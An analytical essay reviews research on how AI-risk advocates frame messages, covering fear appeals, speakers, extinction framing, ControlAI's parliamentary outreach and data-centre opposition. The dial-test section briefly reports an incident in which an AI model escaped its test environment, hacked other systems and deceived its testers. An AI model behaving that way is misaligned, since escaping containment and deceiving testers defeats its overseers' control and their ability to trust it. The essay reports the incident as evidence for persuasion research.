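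Participants also found the stories about victims more vivid. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and concluded that vividness explained the difference. This conclusion is less certain than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign the stories but not how vivid each person found them. A reader may have called a story vivid because it had already frightened her.

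Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) studied this "identifiable victim effect" and pointed out that identifiable victims differ from statistical ones in several ways, any of which could explain why people respond to them differently. For example, a named person has usually already been harmed, while a statistic may describe only a risk.

The most compelling AI story was an invented one about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, while the others came from news reports. So a story can be compelling even if the harm it describes hasn't happened. That is useful to people who campaign about future dangers, but they would have to tell readers that the victim is fictional, and the experiment doesn't show how well such a story works when readers are told this.

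Vivid stories can also mislead. The researchers warned against going too far, and suggested that the television drama *Chernobyl* may have done so for nuclear power. Someone who reads about one child harmed by a chatbot doesn't learn how often this happens. A careful campaigner could open with the child's story and then give the best available figure for how common such harm is, even if that makes the leaflet a little less frightening.

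### "Don't stand by idly"

The Extinction Rebellion trial was about climate change, not AI, but it also tested emotional tone. Shreedhar and colleagues showed Facebook users within 30 kilometres of Birmingham, Cardiff or Oxford an advert for a local talk. Each advert paired a command or a polite request with a picture of a flood, a protest, or a diverse group of people meant to appeal to those who don't see themselves as typical activists. Each user saw one of the six combinations during the week before the talk.

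Commands did better than requests in every city and with every kind of picture. The best combination was "don't stand by idly" with a picture of a flood. Pictures meant to signal inclusivity did worse than pictures of floods. According to the LSE, people aged 45 and over were more likely to click, perhaps because of who uses Facebook.

The effects were small in absolute terms. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on "Tell don't ask"*, reported that the most successful combination of words and picture had a click rate of about 2% in the best city and 1.5% in the other two, so it can't have beaten any rival by more than about two percentage points. Even half a point matters to a group advertising to hundreds of thousands of people. Glessmer also noted that the best combination varied between cities, so the finding about commands is more dependable than the finding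 about floods.

Some people may have clicked out of curiosity or irritation, and the researchers could not measure how many of them came to the talk.

Shreedhar thinks commands worked because they matched the urgency of the situation. If an advert follows a picture of a flooded street with a gentle invitation to learn more, readers may decide it isn't much of an emergency. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. It would also apply to AI, where a leaflet that describes a child in danger and then invites parents to "join the conversation" has the same mismatch.

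Menacing images of AI had no effect on opinion in the earlier finding. The flood pictures may have worked because people in Britain have seen floods on their own streets or on the news, unlike robots from films. Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because Cardiff responded less than Birmingham despite a higher objective risk of flooding. Shreedhar suggests that a risk does little to motivate people unless they know about it and connect it with climate change. A picture of a data centre might also fail with people who have never heard that data centres use a lot of water.

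### Does fear need a remedy?

Many campaigners believe that frightening people backfires. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute between critics, who argue that fear makes people defensive, and supporters, who argue that it improves attitudes and behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has favoured fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance has considered them ineffective.

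*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest study of this question, is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. In each sample, some people saw a more frightening message than others did. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, and AI is not among the topics the paper lists. On average, the more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations further in the intended direction. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be closer to what it recommended about 58 times in 100.

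Several theories predict that fear works only if the message also offers a way out. To test this, Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for efficacy statements, which assure people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. They also compared other features of the messages:

| Feature of the message | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
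| Has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-off action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses personal risk and how bad the harm is | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 20 |
| Stresses how bad the harm is only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |

Frightening messages therefore worked without offering a remedy, but about half as well as those that offered one. The differences for efficacy statements and one-off actions are both larger than chance would easily produce. The differences between the last four rows are less certain. When the researchers analysed behaviour separately, messages that stressed only how bad the harm was had no clear effect on it. AI campaigners who describe a terrible outcome but never say how it could reach the reader risk the same result. In Stone's British survey, people found threats to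 children's safety alarming but not especially likely, so a leaflet about chatbots may need to say more about how likely the harm is than about how bad it would be.

In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones.

The comparison of messages with and without a remedy is mostly between different experiments, which also differed in subject, audience and date, so the remedy may not explain the whole gap. Results also varied widely around the averages. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general circumstance in which fear backfires, but some individual experiments had negative results, including a strongly negative one with 52 smokers in 1966. Fear may also change attitudes and intentions without changing behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54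 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and fear made no difference there.

AI campaigns also have a harder time offering a remedy. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas a parent who signs a petition adds her name to thousands of others supporting a law that may never pass. The most believable remedy might be something she can do at home, such as turning on parental controls. But she might then feel she has dealt with the problem and not sign.

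Climate research offers a more suitable model. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) tested 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one told people that acting together works and that taking action feels good, and it increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Because it combined the two messages, the result can't show which mattered more. Advocates can use both without claiming that a single signature will change the law. An AI group could describe a rule that parents elsewhere had won together, if it had a true example.

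### Does it help if the speaker resembles the audience?

Campaigners often try to match speakers to audiences, sending young canvassers to students and older ones to pensioners. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps. It pooled 6,139 observations from eight experiments, none of which was about AI. In six, canvassers talked to voters about transgender people, immigration or abortion, and in the other two, Democrats and Republicans talked to each other on video calls.

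In the doorstep experiments, chance decided which canvasser visited which voter, so some pairs happened to share an age group, gender or race and others did not. The researchers could then calculate:

benefit of a match = effect of the conversation in matched pairs − effect in unmatched pairs

Matching by race added an estimated 0.007 standard deviations to the effect, with a 95% range of about −0.05 to 0.06. The conversations had an average effect of about 0.10. A match might therefore help slightly, but probably not enough to justify arranging it. Results for gender and age were similar. Very few pairs matched on all three, so the researchers could not rule out a large benefit from a complete match. The estimate for voters of colour alone was also close to zero but much less precise.

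Broockman and colleagues asked a small group of academics and campaign professionals to predict this result, and 80% expected instead that a racial match would make the conversations more persuasive.

One explanation is that people in a conversation have to listen and reply, so they think about what the other person is saying and pay less attention to who is saying it. If so, the finding may not apply to a leaflet that someone only glances at. That reader might rely much more on the speaker's photograph and job title.

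### A scientist or a journalist?

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI's environmental impact also varied the messenger, which makes it a rare test of speakers on the subject of AI. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that it consumes as much as whole nations do. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then said whether they expected AI to affect the environment well or badly, on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each version moved them compared with a control group that read nothing:

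| | Scientist | News outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the positive to the negative text moved beliefs by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved them by at most 2. The messenger significantly affected only one outcome, people's interest in buying a fridge with AI, and the researchers measured so many outcomes that this could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues point to an earlier study of household heating choices, which compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. It also found that the content of the message mattered but the messenger did not.

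However, the AI experiment compared two fairly similar messengers. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions drew on scientists' authority. Neither came from someone the reader knew or someone with an obvious reason to lie. The researchers also excluded inattentive participants, who are more likely to be swayed by a message's source.

Older research broadly finds that credible speakers persuade better than speakers with little credibility, as Broockman and colleagues acknowledge. The fear studies are less consistent. In a 1975 study that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, frightening messages worked much better when they came from a credible source, but in another from 2008 they worked slightly worse. A campaign should avoid a speaker the audience distrusts, but it may gain little by replacing one respectable stranger with another.

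### What about trusted local speakers?

None of these experiments tested the usual advice, which is to find someone local whom people already trust. A canvasser of the same age and race as the voter is still a stranger. Family doctors, head teachers and food bank organisers may look nothing like the people they talk to, but those people have known them for years and have seen whether their advice was good.

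The local research staff whom Cumbrian farmers came to trust fit that description. This is a single case and not an experiment, but it suggests that trust comes from how someone behaves over time. If so, a campaign can't gain trust by putting a local person's face on a leaflet that head office wrote. A doctor on such a leaflet who can't answer a question about chatbots may lose some credibility without helping the campaign much.

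To test properly whether a local speaker makes a difference, researchers would need to have a known local person deliver a message in some places and an equally qualified outsider deliver the same message in others. They would need to record who attended as well as who changed their mind, because a local speaker may help most in reaching an audience. A head teacher can put chatbots on the agenda of a parents' evening, whereas an AI researcher from another city would first have to persuade her to let him speak.

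## Should advocates lead with the risk of human extinction?

Campaigners who fear that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to open with that fear. Extinction came last in both studies of which harms move people to act, yet a small British group has persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to sign a statement with "extinction" in its first sentence. No experiment seems to have compared a message that opens with extinction with one that works up to it from an everyday worry. The evidence suggests that many people dismiss the danger because they find it hard to believe, and that a real example may convince some of them better than a famous name.

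### Why might people turn away from the subject?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with anything that has no link to their own lives. Psychologists have studied all three tendencies for decades, but Trippenbach and colleagues only inferred that they explain the result. Their survey recorded which messages people chose but not their reasons.

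The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and play down or reject the information. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the kind of title that Trippenbach and colleagues expect to catch people's attention and then trigger this defence.

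Yet some of their best evidence involves death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after a teenager's suicide, and messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. The meta-analysis of fear appeals is also evidence against a general rule that frightening messages fail. Perhaps people find a stranger's death easier to think about than their own, but an advocate could also describe a catastrophe from a stranger's point of view.

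The second habit is expecting growth to continue in a straight line. If something doubles every six months, it is four times its original size after one year and 1,024 times after five. Someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line would expect only 16 times after five years. Even highly educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues think the bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feel unrealistic.

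That is plausible for claims about how soon a disaster could happen. But it doesn't explain why jobs beat extinction, since a sudden wave of job losses would depend on the same rapid progress. An advocate can also describe the danger without a growth curve, for example by saying that companies are building systems they don't know how to control.

The third habit is the self-reference effect, which means that people remember information better when they have connected it with themselves. But remembering something doesn't mean they will campaign about it. Messages about children appealed even to people who have none, and the Social Change Lab linked action to concern for others. So a harm doesn't have to affect readers personally, though they probably need to be able to picture it.

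Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public. They explain in a footnote that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and that millions of viewers remembered the bombing of the Second World War. This explanation fits the self-reference effect, but the film's influence counts against the argument about death, because few films can have reminded people of death more forcefully.

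A simpler explanation is that people don't think extinction will happen. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked 4,800 Americans to rate the effects of AI. Participants thought existential risks were much less likely than present harms, but that the impact would be about equal if either occurred. Other Americans have explained why they disagreed with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reasons were that other problems mattered more (36%), that AI would not cause extinction (23%) and that it was not a threat yet (22%). People may not know their real reasons, and someone who is avoiding the thought of death might well say that other problems matter more.

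The two explanations lead to different advice. An advocate should change the subject if people can't bear to think about extinction, but she needs better evidence that it could happen if they find it far-fetched. The fear research somewhat supports the second approach, since messages tended to work better when they stressed the reader's own risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people who already campaign against human extinction are unusual, because they heard about a mortal danger and acted on it. Under either explanation, this makes them poor judges of how the same warning will affect everyone else.

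### Has worry about losing control of AI fallen?

Campaigners disagree about whether years of warnings have made people more afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls. Other campaigners say that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If it did fall that far, concern dropped sharply while experts were warning most loudly.

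People cite Seismic's research for both claims. Measuring a two-year trend requires comparing Seismic's 2025 survey with an earlier one. The two figures would show a fall only if both surveys asked the same question of similar people and counted the same answers as "concerned".

Counting different answers as "concerned" could produce such a gap. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 31% of American adults were extremely concerned about losing human oversight, 27% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. A headline writer could report 31%, 58% or 85% from the same question in the same week. The first two figures differ by 27 points, nearly as much as the supposed fall.

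*US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that Americans worried more about AI in general in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Fear of losing control could still have fallen while other worries grew, but a drop from 67% to 36% would be surprising. Advocates should not repeat those figures without checking that the questions match, and it is safer to assume that this fear has stayed roughly steady.

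Steady concern does not show that people fear extinction, either. "Loss of human oversight" could mean a machine that nobody can switch off, or a bank's software refusing a loan when there is no person to complain to. An advocate who cites the 58% as support for her views on extinction is probably counting many people who were worried about problems like the loan refusal.

### The case for saying it directly

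In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares argues that advocates have lost more by hiding their fears than by stating them. MIRI is an American non-profit that warns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to Soares, listeners copy the speaker's attitude. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed to hold it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as a serious concern that leading scientists share.

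He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, which could begin in as little as three years.

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file something like annual safety reports. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because he thinks it looked "fishy" to ask for annual reports on something that might kill everyone. He noticed that prominent politicians who opposed AI regulation talked about competition with China and protecting established companies,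 as if AI were an ordinary industry. He accepts that the bill's failure fits both views.

Soares's main evidence is the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals the authors approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. He also reports that cold emails to very famous people mostly went unanswered, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

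These endorsements show that some respected people will back a blunt message in public, which many advocates had doubted. They are much weaker evidence that a blunt leaflet would persuade people, because the authors chose whom to approach, sometimes through friends of friends, and those readers had a whole book to follow the argument. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified endorsement, doubted that AI is on course to cause extinction but still wanted guardrails against the worst outcomes, so he could support action without accepting the book's main claim.

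Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, sets out four objections to campaigning on jobs, deepfakes or water use when extinction is the real worry:

1. It is dishonest, and people notice when an argument doesn't quite match what the speaker believes.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because politicians respond better to direct talk about superintelligence.
3. Solving the other problems won't solve this one.
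4. There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

The third objection doesn't depend on how popular extinction is as a subject. A campaign about children's use of chatbots might win an age limit, but that wouldn't stop a company from building a superintelligence. Soares accepts that the problems overlap somewhat, and independent testing could help with both if the tests covered both. So what advocates should lead with depends partly on the policy they want. They can argue for independent testing on several grounds, but they will struggle to explain a worldwide ban on superintelligence without mentioning extinction.

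The fourth objection is less convincing, because having little time is also a reason for advocates not to spend it on a message most people reject.

An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, reached a similar view from experience. The organiser had expected people who joined over copyright or other grievances to start worrying about extinction, much as some people become vegan for the environment and later come to care about animals, but gave up on the idea after about a year. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention.

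The organiser wasn't sure why this failed, and we can't rule out a poor advert or a bad week from one person's account. The artists may have wanted only help with copyright and seen no reason to join a group with a different purpose. Still, this is a rare report from someone who tried the indirect approach and wanted it to work. It suggests that advocates can't assume people will move from one concern to another on their own.

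PauseAI kept using current events. It later protested against Google DeepMind over what the organiser considered broken safety commitments, which gave people something specific to be angry about. The group also cited extinction in its signs and speeches as a main reason to care, so people at the protest knew what it was really worried about.

### A hundred parliamentarians

The best record of advocates talking directly about extinction comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by the group's adviser on Parliament, describes the first months of its effort to brief British parliamentarians and ask them to sign a public statement. About a third of those briefed signed it.

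García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that MPs and staff who saw a draft all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, put the total at 125 by early May, about 9% of all parliamentarians in Westminster and the devolved legislatures. Among those who took a meeting and had not already backed the campaign, nearly half then signed.

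lgonza and a co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained signatures at a rate of about 94 a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar method of seeking named support, averaged about 45. The co-authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded, a conflict of interest that they declare. They also chose the comparisons. But the signatures are public, and they clearly disprove the prediction that nobody would sign.

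The signatures don't show that the word "extinction" helped. ControlAI didn't test a statement without it, which might have gained fewer signatures or many more. A cautious MP could also sign the statement while thinking extinction unlikely. Its first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. In the rest, signatories praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

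The briefings also combine the extinction warning with trusted names, an explanation and a remedy, so the total number of signatures doesn't show which of these persuaded people to sign. García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and an unknown campaigner then has to prove it. Instead, the parliamentarian reads the 2023 statement and the list of people who signed it. The campaigner then explains that developers train AI without fully understanding the result, and finishes with a request. After one parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do, García Martínez started to mention next steps earlier.

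Leading with extinction may not work as well on the public. A parliamentarian who accepts a 45-minute briefing has already agreed to listen, and considering threats to the country is part of the job. Parliamentarians can also question a minister or propose an amendment, whereas a voter may feel unable to do anything about superintelligence. Some signatures also came from the campaign's momentum. According to García Martínez, the work became easier after 40 or 50 people had signed, because supporters introduced colleagues and each new signatory took less of a risk.

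García Martínez thinks that sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt existing laws and want to understand AI better. So news about this present harm may be part of the reason they agreed even to a briefing on extinction.

ControlAI has since drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes growing numbers of briefings in Canada, Germany and the United States. To test which opening works better at these briefings, staff could toss a coin before each one to decide whether to begin with the extinction statement or with deepfakes, make the same request at the end, and count how many people sign after each opening.

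### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from biased decisions, misinformation and other harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States but partly in Britain.

Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read items about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various effects, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

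| What participants rated after reading about existential risk | Study | Scale | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 |
| Whether AI could cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| Whether AI could cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
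| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but present harms remained people's top concerns. The fall of 0.42 in the second study complicates this. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not appear again in the larger third study. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The headlines may distract people slightly from present harms, but the experiments found no consistent evidence that they do.

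The results also count against a strong version of the argument about death, in which people automatically reject anything that reminds them of extinction. The headlines made extinction seem more possible, though only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People might still accept the idea for a few minutes and then push it away, or believe it and do nothing.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought straight after reading. Many critics are at least as worried about newspapers, funders and ministers, who have limited space, money and time. A minister who spends a week preparing for a summit on superintelligence can't spend that week on biased benefits software, even if she cares about both. A survey of the public can't show whether institutions make this trade-off. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate should not be "either-or", and that seems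 right for a leaflet, which can probably mention extinction without making readers stop caring about their children's chatbots.

### From present problems to future ones

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to connect the two subjects. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction moment by moment as they hear a message. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of American conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script it ended up recommending has four steps:

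1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, in the form of a recent incident.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Specific rules, including government testing, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

The third step failed with conservatives in the first round. The script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing.

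For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with a real incident in which an AI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed real. This fits the idea that people had dismissed extinction because they found it hard to believe.

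But Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. The new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were thinking the same. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked much better. The rounds took place weeks apart, and there was no control group. The incident probably explains some of the improvement, especially given how people talked about it, but the test can't show how much.

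Engagious's results also don't show that advocates need to start with present problems. Engagious expected that order to work and used it in both rounds, so nobody heard a script that opened with the incident. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the same four parts in different orders.

The result for company leaders seems to conflict with ControlAI's experience, since its briefings rely on a statement that Altman and Amodei signed. But the list of signatories that parliamentarians see also includes independent scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers. Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors, and García Martínez can answer them immediately. Advocates can't do that for a sceptical reader of a leaflet, so it would be safer for the leaflet to use the incident or an independent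 scientist.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A group that only wants independent testing may therefore not need to convince anyone about extinction. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement, so an advocate who wants a treaty on superintelligence might begin with rivalry between countries.

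Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed the safety message, and participants doubted many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This is mildly encouraging for advocates, but a company with a large advertising budget might write a better script.

### When one case stands for many

A real incident persuades people partly because it is easy to remember, but people also tend to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic). Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the suicide of Adam Raine may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. They still conclude that vivid stories can help make AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be".

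Part of the story's power may come from a mistake that the campaigner could correct, which is awkward for a campaign that wants people to trust it. Still, one case is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. Investigators look for a fault after a single plane crash, and a single death can show that a chatbot lacks an obvious safeguard. The story becomes misleading when readers face a decision that depends on how often such cases happen, such as whether to take away a daughter's phone or whether a council should spend money on chatbot safety instead of road safety.

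A campaign can check quite cheaply whether the story in its leaflet needs a statistic beside it. It could ask people who have read the leaflet to guess how many teenage users in every 100,000 suffer serious harm. If the best estimate were 5 and the typical reader guessed 500, the leaflet would clearly need the statistic. If nobody has a good estimate, the leaflet should say so.

The incident in the dial tests raises the same difficulty, because it shows that a model can escape from a test environment but gives little evidence about the chance that a future model will kill everyone. Some participants may have been too dismissive before they heard about it and too frightened afterwards. Engagious couldn't tell whether this happened because it didn't ask them to estimate that chance.

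Advocates who lead with extinction can also mislead people about how likely it is. The 2023 statement calls for reducing the risk but doesn't say that extinction is likely. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as extinction at 5%. That is alarming, but an advocate who tells a meeting that the experts expect everyone to die misrepresents their views.

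### Is it honest to open with jobs?

Suppose an advocate mainly fears extinction, but her leaflet is about jobs. If she also believes that AI will put people out of work and that her proposed law would help them, everything in the leaflet may be true. People often give the reason that matters most to the listener. A doctor may tell a smoker how much money he would save by quitting, although she is more worried about his lungs.

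Soares is describing a different speaker, who thinks the jobs argument is secondary but presents it as her reason for coming. She may have to defend claims she has hardly thought about. If someone asks whether retraining would solve the problem, she can only answer honestly that it wouldn't address the one she cares about. For similar reasons, an advocate who fears an AI takeover shouldn't use FrameWorks's calming definition of AI unless she believes the reassurance.

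One way to judge a message is to ask whether the audience would object if they later learned all the speaker's reasons. For example, a parent might sign a petition for independent testing because of the leaflet about the thirteen-year-old, then find out that the group mainly hopes the tests will catch a system capable of killing everyone. If the tests would also check what chatbots say to unhappy children, she might be surprised but probably wouldn't object. If they would only check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, she has been misled about what she signed.

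This test can be too strict. The parent might object only because she thinks people who worry about extinction are ridiculous, and few campaigns could survive if every supporter had to approve of every motive. It is better to ask whether she would feel that the group had hidden something she needed to know. The test can also be too lenient. Someone who has already signed may defend her decision out of pride, and someone who likes the law may not mind having been manipulated into supporting it.

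Supporters of the indirect approach can also say that they aren't hiding anything, since Trippenbach and colleagues explain in public that campaigns about everyday concerns could create demand for rules that reduce AI's wider risks. But a parent with a leaflet hasn't read their paper, so what matters to her is what the group tells people when it asks for their support. In the later account of ControlAI's briefings, García Martínez gives a good practical rule, which is to avoid any message that would have to change from one audience to another. The group can stress chatbots to parents and jobs to trade unions, as long as it would be happy for each to read the other's leaflet.

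The group could also test whether mentioning the risk of extinction loses signatures. Two versions of the leaflet would open with the thirteen-year-old and ask for the same law, but one would add, "Some of us also fear that much more powerful AI could one day threaten everyone's lives." If both versions collect about the same number of signatures, the group has no reason to leave the sentence out. If the version with the sentence collects far fewer, the group should ask people why they refused. Some may find the idea absurd, in which case the sentence needs a real example to support it. Others may say that they no longer trust the group's reasons for wanting the law, which would mean that some people who signed the shorter leaflet would not have signed if they had known about this fear.

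## Have campaigns built on everyday concerns changed policy?

Campaigns built on everyday concerns have changed policy, but mostly on those concerns themselves. Residents have stopped or delayed dozens of American data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, and bereaved parents have helped to win rules for chatbots. Laws on the most capable AI models were won largely by people who argued openly about catastrophe. There is little evidence so far that winning on an everyday concern leads to rules on advanced AI.

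### What opponents of data centres won

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that people who live near proposed data centers worry about water, electricity, cooling noise and the amount of land involved. Many ask who will pay for new power lines. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), thought the cost goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility", not the developer. AI itself is seldom the main complaint, although *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) lists its threat to jobs among the reasons for opposition.

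In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in El Paso, Texas, says rural people saw "the same people who are closing our schools" give billions to data centres. This resembles what Trippenbach and colleagues call the grievance complex, and here people did bring up AI's infrastructure while talking about something else.

The usual figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI company 10a Labs. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reports that opposition blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of data center projects in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports nearly as much in the first three months of 2026 alone, with 75 projects worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the next three months. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first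 quarter, then to 843 in the second.

These totals probably overstate what campaigners achieved. They count a project that starts six months late together with one that a council has stopped, and the tracker sells its detailed reports, which gives it some incentive to report large numbers. Projects also run late for other reasons. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the data centres due in 2026 to be late, and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and equipment shortages as causes alongside local opposition.

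On 3 November 2026, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, among other limits. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, Ohio, also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a data centre for Meta. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Data centre measures also tend to reach the ballot where people already care about the issue, so the results don't show how American towns in general would vote.

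New York's governor also signed an order in July that pauses new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The pause lasts up to a year, ABC News reported in *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). By early December a stricter bill was on its way to the governor, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). Maine's legislature had approved a statewide pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

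In September, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He still lost the November election to a candidate who wanted a longer pause. Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides such races, and voters had many other complaints, including the price of groceries.

### Did any of this regulate AI?

The local measures that Bonatesta lists and New York's order govern where a company can build, how much power it can draw and who pays. None of them sets a rule for AI models. A company that gives up on a site in Ohio can train the same model in another state, with no more testing than before.

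Some people who fear advanced AI would still count this as progress, because training the largest models takes enormous computing power. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If developers can't replace that capacity elsewhere, AI development might slow. But a delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time for safety work, which zoning rules don't require.

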